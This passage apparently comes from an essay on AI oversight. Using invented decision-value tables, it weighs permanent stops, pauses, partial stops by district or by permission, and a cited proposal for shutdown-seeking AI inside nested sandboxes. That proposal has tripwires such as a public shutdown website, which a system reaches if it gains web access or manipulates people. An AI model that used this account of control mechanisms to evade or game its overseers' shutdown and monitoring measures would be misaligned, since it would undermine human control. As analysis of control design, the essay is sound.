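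The everyday version of precaution is "stop if in doubt". It suits a machine tool, which is safe when off and takes a minute to restart. For the utility, its merits depend on what happens after the stop. The table returns to a 10 per cent chance that the agent is faulty, and assumes that any investigation gives the right answer:

| What the manager does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Stops the agent for good | −4.45 |
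| Continues without investigating | −1 |
| Investigates while the agent runs, with an even chance that any fault does its damage first | 3.78 |
| Stops with all the risks of a permanent stop, investigates, and restarts the agent if it is sound | 4.55 |
| Pauses at a cost of 1 point, investigates, and restarts the agent if it is sound | 7.56 |

A permanent stop and a stop with a possible restart carry the same immediate risks, but the chance to restart is worth 9 points. Without that chance, stopping when in doubt is worse than continuing as before.

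Delay has a downside whether or not the agent is running. While it runs, every extra 10 percentage points in the chance that a fault does its damage first lowers the value of investigating by about 1 point. While it is paused, the utility loses the agent's work. If each day of the pause lowered the value by 1 point, a five-day pause would be slightly worse than investigating with the agent running. The manager therefore needs a deadline for deciding as well as a reason for pausing.

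The rule also has to specify how much doubt is enough, because operators of an unpredictable agent always have some. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert is one way to do this.

### Stopping part of the system

The manager could also test a stop in one of the network's districts. Suppose there are ten equal districts and effects are proportional to the number of districts, so a bad stop in one loses 4 points instead of 40. On average, stopping the agent there scores 0.345 points lower than letting it continue. What she learns improves her decision about the other nine by 0.405 points, so the trial gains her only 0.06 points overall, which is hardly worth the effort. If the bad result of continuing were −134.5, the same trial would gain her about 3.2 points. A trial stop is therefore most useful when the case for stopping and the case for continuing are nearly equal.

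*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value change when people can choose how much land to develop instead of all or none. Partial stops complicate the manager's choice too, because harm may not grow in proportion to how much is stopped. One Waymo taxi pausing at a dark junction was a nuisance, but many pausing at once jammed the streets. Similarly, the one remaining scheduler might manage a single district easily and fail completely with ten. Stopping the agent in one district as a trial also leaves it running in the other nine, where it could notice the change and adapt to it.

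She can divide the stop by permission instead of by district. The agent might keep planning the pumps while a person approves every electricity purchase and chemical order. If this lowers its usual benefit from 10 points to 6 but limits the bad result to −20, then with a 10 per cent chance of a fault its average value is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4. This is better than either continuing unchanged or stopping completely, and it remains so for any chance of a fault between about 5 and 40 per cent. These figures are also invented, and they assume that the approver can recognise a bad order. But this kind of partial stop prevents the agent from taking the actions that are hardest to undo without approval, while the pumps stay under the system that has experience running them.

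### After a system shuts itself down

People can learn something about an AI system from a stop, but this helps only if they take notice. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a design in which they might not. Developers would give an AI system the main goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work if it could not achieve the first. They would run it inside two nested sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). The inner sandbox would be fairly weak, with an off button just outside it, and the outer one would be as strong as possible.

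The developers would ensure that any dangerous ability also let the system reach its own shutdown button. For example, they might set up a public website that triggers a shutdown when anyone visits it. A system that gained free access to the web, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages for it, could then shut itself down at once. The mechanism would act only when the system became too powerful.

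Conitzer asks what the developers would do next. They could study how the system reached the button and restart it only if they understood what had happened, or they could immediately make the button harder to reach and switch the system back on, which would defeat the purpose of the safeguard. Competition might push them towards the quicker course, with each company accepting a little more risk than the last. Conitzer sketches a proof that the method would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous system, but one assumption is that people stop building stronger systems after the first one shuts itself down.

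No button design can guarantee that. OpenAI stopped testing on 5 July 2026 and resumed two days later with the same models. A developer who plans to restart regardless of what caused the stop loses time and learns nothing useful from it.

Conitzer also considers a system that works well for years without finding a way to the button, then shuts itself down after people have come to depend on it, perhaps even for their survival. To reduce this risk, he suggests giving the system routes to the button that it will either find immediately or never find. People might also go back to an earlier, slightly weaker system, if the damage happened slowly enough. But if the newer system had learned how to reach the button from a widely publicised discovery, the older one might use the same discovery to shut itself down too. The utility's old scheduling program would at least not have that weakness, since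 it has no goal of being shut down.
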